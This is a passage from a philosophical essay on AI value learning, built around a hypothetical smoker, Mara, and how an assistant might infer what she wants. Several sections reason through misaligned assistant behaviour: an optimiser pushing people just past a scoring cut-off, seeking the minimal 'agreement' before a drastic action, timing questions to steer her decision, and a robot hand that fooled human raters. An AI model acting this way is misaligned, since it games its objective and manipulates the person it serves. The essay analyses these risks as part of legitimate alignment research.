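On these measures, rival interpretations seem to limit value learning more. Without assumptions about Mara, the assistant risks ten times as much regret as it does in the narrow case of vagueness. It can't reduce that risk by watching her, and it can't tell that anything is wrong. The cautious rules either stop it from acting or leave it to choose by coin toss. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Joar Skalse doubts that anyone will ever remove all ambiguity and modelling error when inferring rewards from behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

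But designers can build assumptions into an assistant, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives an example of how much one assumption can help. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes praised it when it had only moved in front of the ball, because they thought it had taken hold. A learner that doesn't account for this mistake will infer that people like to see the hand in front of the ball, while one that is given the viewers' beliefs can infer that they like to see the ball grasped.

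Lang and Forré treat a viewer's feedback as the sum of how much she likes each feature of what happened, weighted by how strongly she believes the feature was present. If the learner knows these beliefs, and they vary enough, it can work out what she likes from her feedback. But if every video that looked to her like a successful grasp also looked fast, the learner couldn't tell from her praise which of the two she cared about. They acknowledge that nobody can describe a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features she thinks in, and they look for weaker assumptions that would still be enough. Still, their result shows that an assumption about how someone arrives at her judgements can rule out a whole family of rival values.

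If people's shared assumptions rule out most rival accounts of Mara, vagueness may be the limit that remains, since her brother would still be a borderline case. On this view, a learner could resolve most rival interpretations by learning more about people, but borderline cases would remain a problem however much it knew.

A powerful optimiser might also make borderline cases more common. Suppose an assistant scores a point for each smoker in town who comes to want to stop, and its designers have set the cut-off at 0.6. Raising someone's fit from 0.1 to 0.6 takes less effort than raising it to 0.9, so the assistant will aim for 0.6 and move on, leaving the town with many people who only just count as wanting to stop. The designers could respond by awarding a point only when someone counts on every permitted cut-off. The assistant would then aim for the highest permitted cut-off. If nobody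 can settle whether that is 0.7 or 0.71, many people would end up where it is unclear whether they count on every permitted cut-off.

This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental result. A town full of smokers who fit the stereotype to degree 0.7 is not a disaster, but the danger is greater where passing a threshold permits something drastic. If the assistant needs Mara's agreement to treat her, and gains a lot from treating her, it has reason to look for the least that could count as agreement. Rival interpretations create a similar incentive, though. The assistant that treated Mara on a 1 per cent chance that the treatment would change what she wanted also favoured the option on which the accounts disagreed most.

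### Can Mara settle the matter herself?

Suppose Mara decides on Sunday to stop smoking. If she was a borderline case, her decision can settle whether she wants to stop, which no amount of evidence could have done. She throws away the packet, tells her friends and starts to turn cigarettes down on Fridays, and after a few weeks she clearly fits the stereotype of someone who wants to stop. Her decision didn't reveal a desire she already had, because before she made it there was no fact about whether she wanted to stop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and if so, many ordinary desires come about in this way.

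A decision settles the question only if it lasts, and many smokers who decide to stop on 1 January are smoking again by the tenth. The decision can also depend on who asks and when. Mara may decide to stop if the assistant raises the subject on Saturday morning, but decide to enjoy herself and stop worrying if it raises the subject on Friday evening among her friends. Since she could reasonably decide either way, an assistant that chooses when to ask largely determines her answer. Her decision legitimately ends the vagueness only if she would stand by it knowing how the question came up.

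With rival interpretations, each account can also explain the decision. On the craving account, Mara thinks clearly on Sunday and resolves to do what she has always wanted. On the inhibition account, the decision is another effect of her upbringing. If she doesn't smoke for a year, either she has beaten the craving or the inhibition has spread to the last four kinds of evening. Armstrong and Mindermann reject simply relying on a person's own view of how rational she is. That view depends on her history and on how someone puts the issue to her, so an account built on it would partly describe those influences.

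But a decision can have authority without being good evidence. If Mara asks a friend to lock the drawer, the friend can do it because she asked, without any opinion about cravings or inhibitions. Deferring to her also rests on a normative assumption, and someone convinced of the inhibition account will object that it effectively lets her parents decide. Still, many people who disagree about Mara's real desire could agree that she should decide what happens to her cigarettes.

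Rival interpretations therefore seem to limit value learning more, at least while designers are unsure which assumptions about people to build in. Vagueness is harder to eliminate by learning, but it usually causes fewer problems, because a person can often make up her mind and a compromise often loses little. This comparison would change if desires were vague over a very wide range, or if people's shared assumptions excluded nearly every serious rival interpretation.

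### Aiming at something other than preferences

The assistant needs w only because its job is to give Mara what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong job. They object to what they call the preferentist approach, on which a system is aligned with a person if it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible. That approach treats her preferences as fixed, complete and independent of context, and it is unclear what alignment would mean once they change or, like Mara's, conflict from one context to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use reward learning only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything they care about on a single scale.

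In its place, they propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. It might include a rule that the assistant locks up someone's belongings only at her request and returns them a fixed time after she asks.

An assistant that followed this rule wouldn't have to choose between the craving account and the inhibition account, because Mara has made the same request on both. The proposal therefore avoids much of the interpretation-based indeterminacy about her motives, but the assistant still has to interpret her words. If it learns the standard by watching how good assistants behave, it also faces a version of the original problem, because their behaviour alone can't show which of their actions follow the standard and which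 are lapses.

Vagueness also remains, since words like "request", "harm" and "pressure" have borderline cases. Mara might say with a laugh on Friday, "You'd better lock that drawer", and nobody could say whether that was a request. But a negotiated rule can settle some of this vagueness by stipulation. If everyone agrees that the assistant will return the key after fifteen minutes, nobody has to believe that fifteen is the correct number. A cut-off for what Mara wants is harder to stipulate, because it is supposed to describe her.

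The rule also has a drawback. If Mara never asks for help, the drawer stays unlocked, and on the craving account she goes on smoking for years with an assistant that could have helped her stop. A good assistant could offer to lock the drawer, but there are also borderline cases of when repeated offers become pressure.
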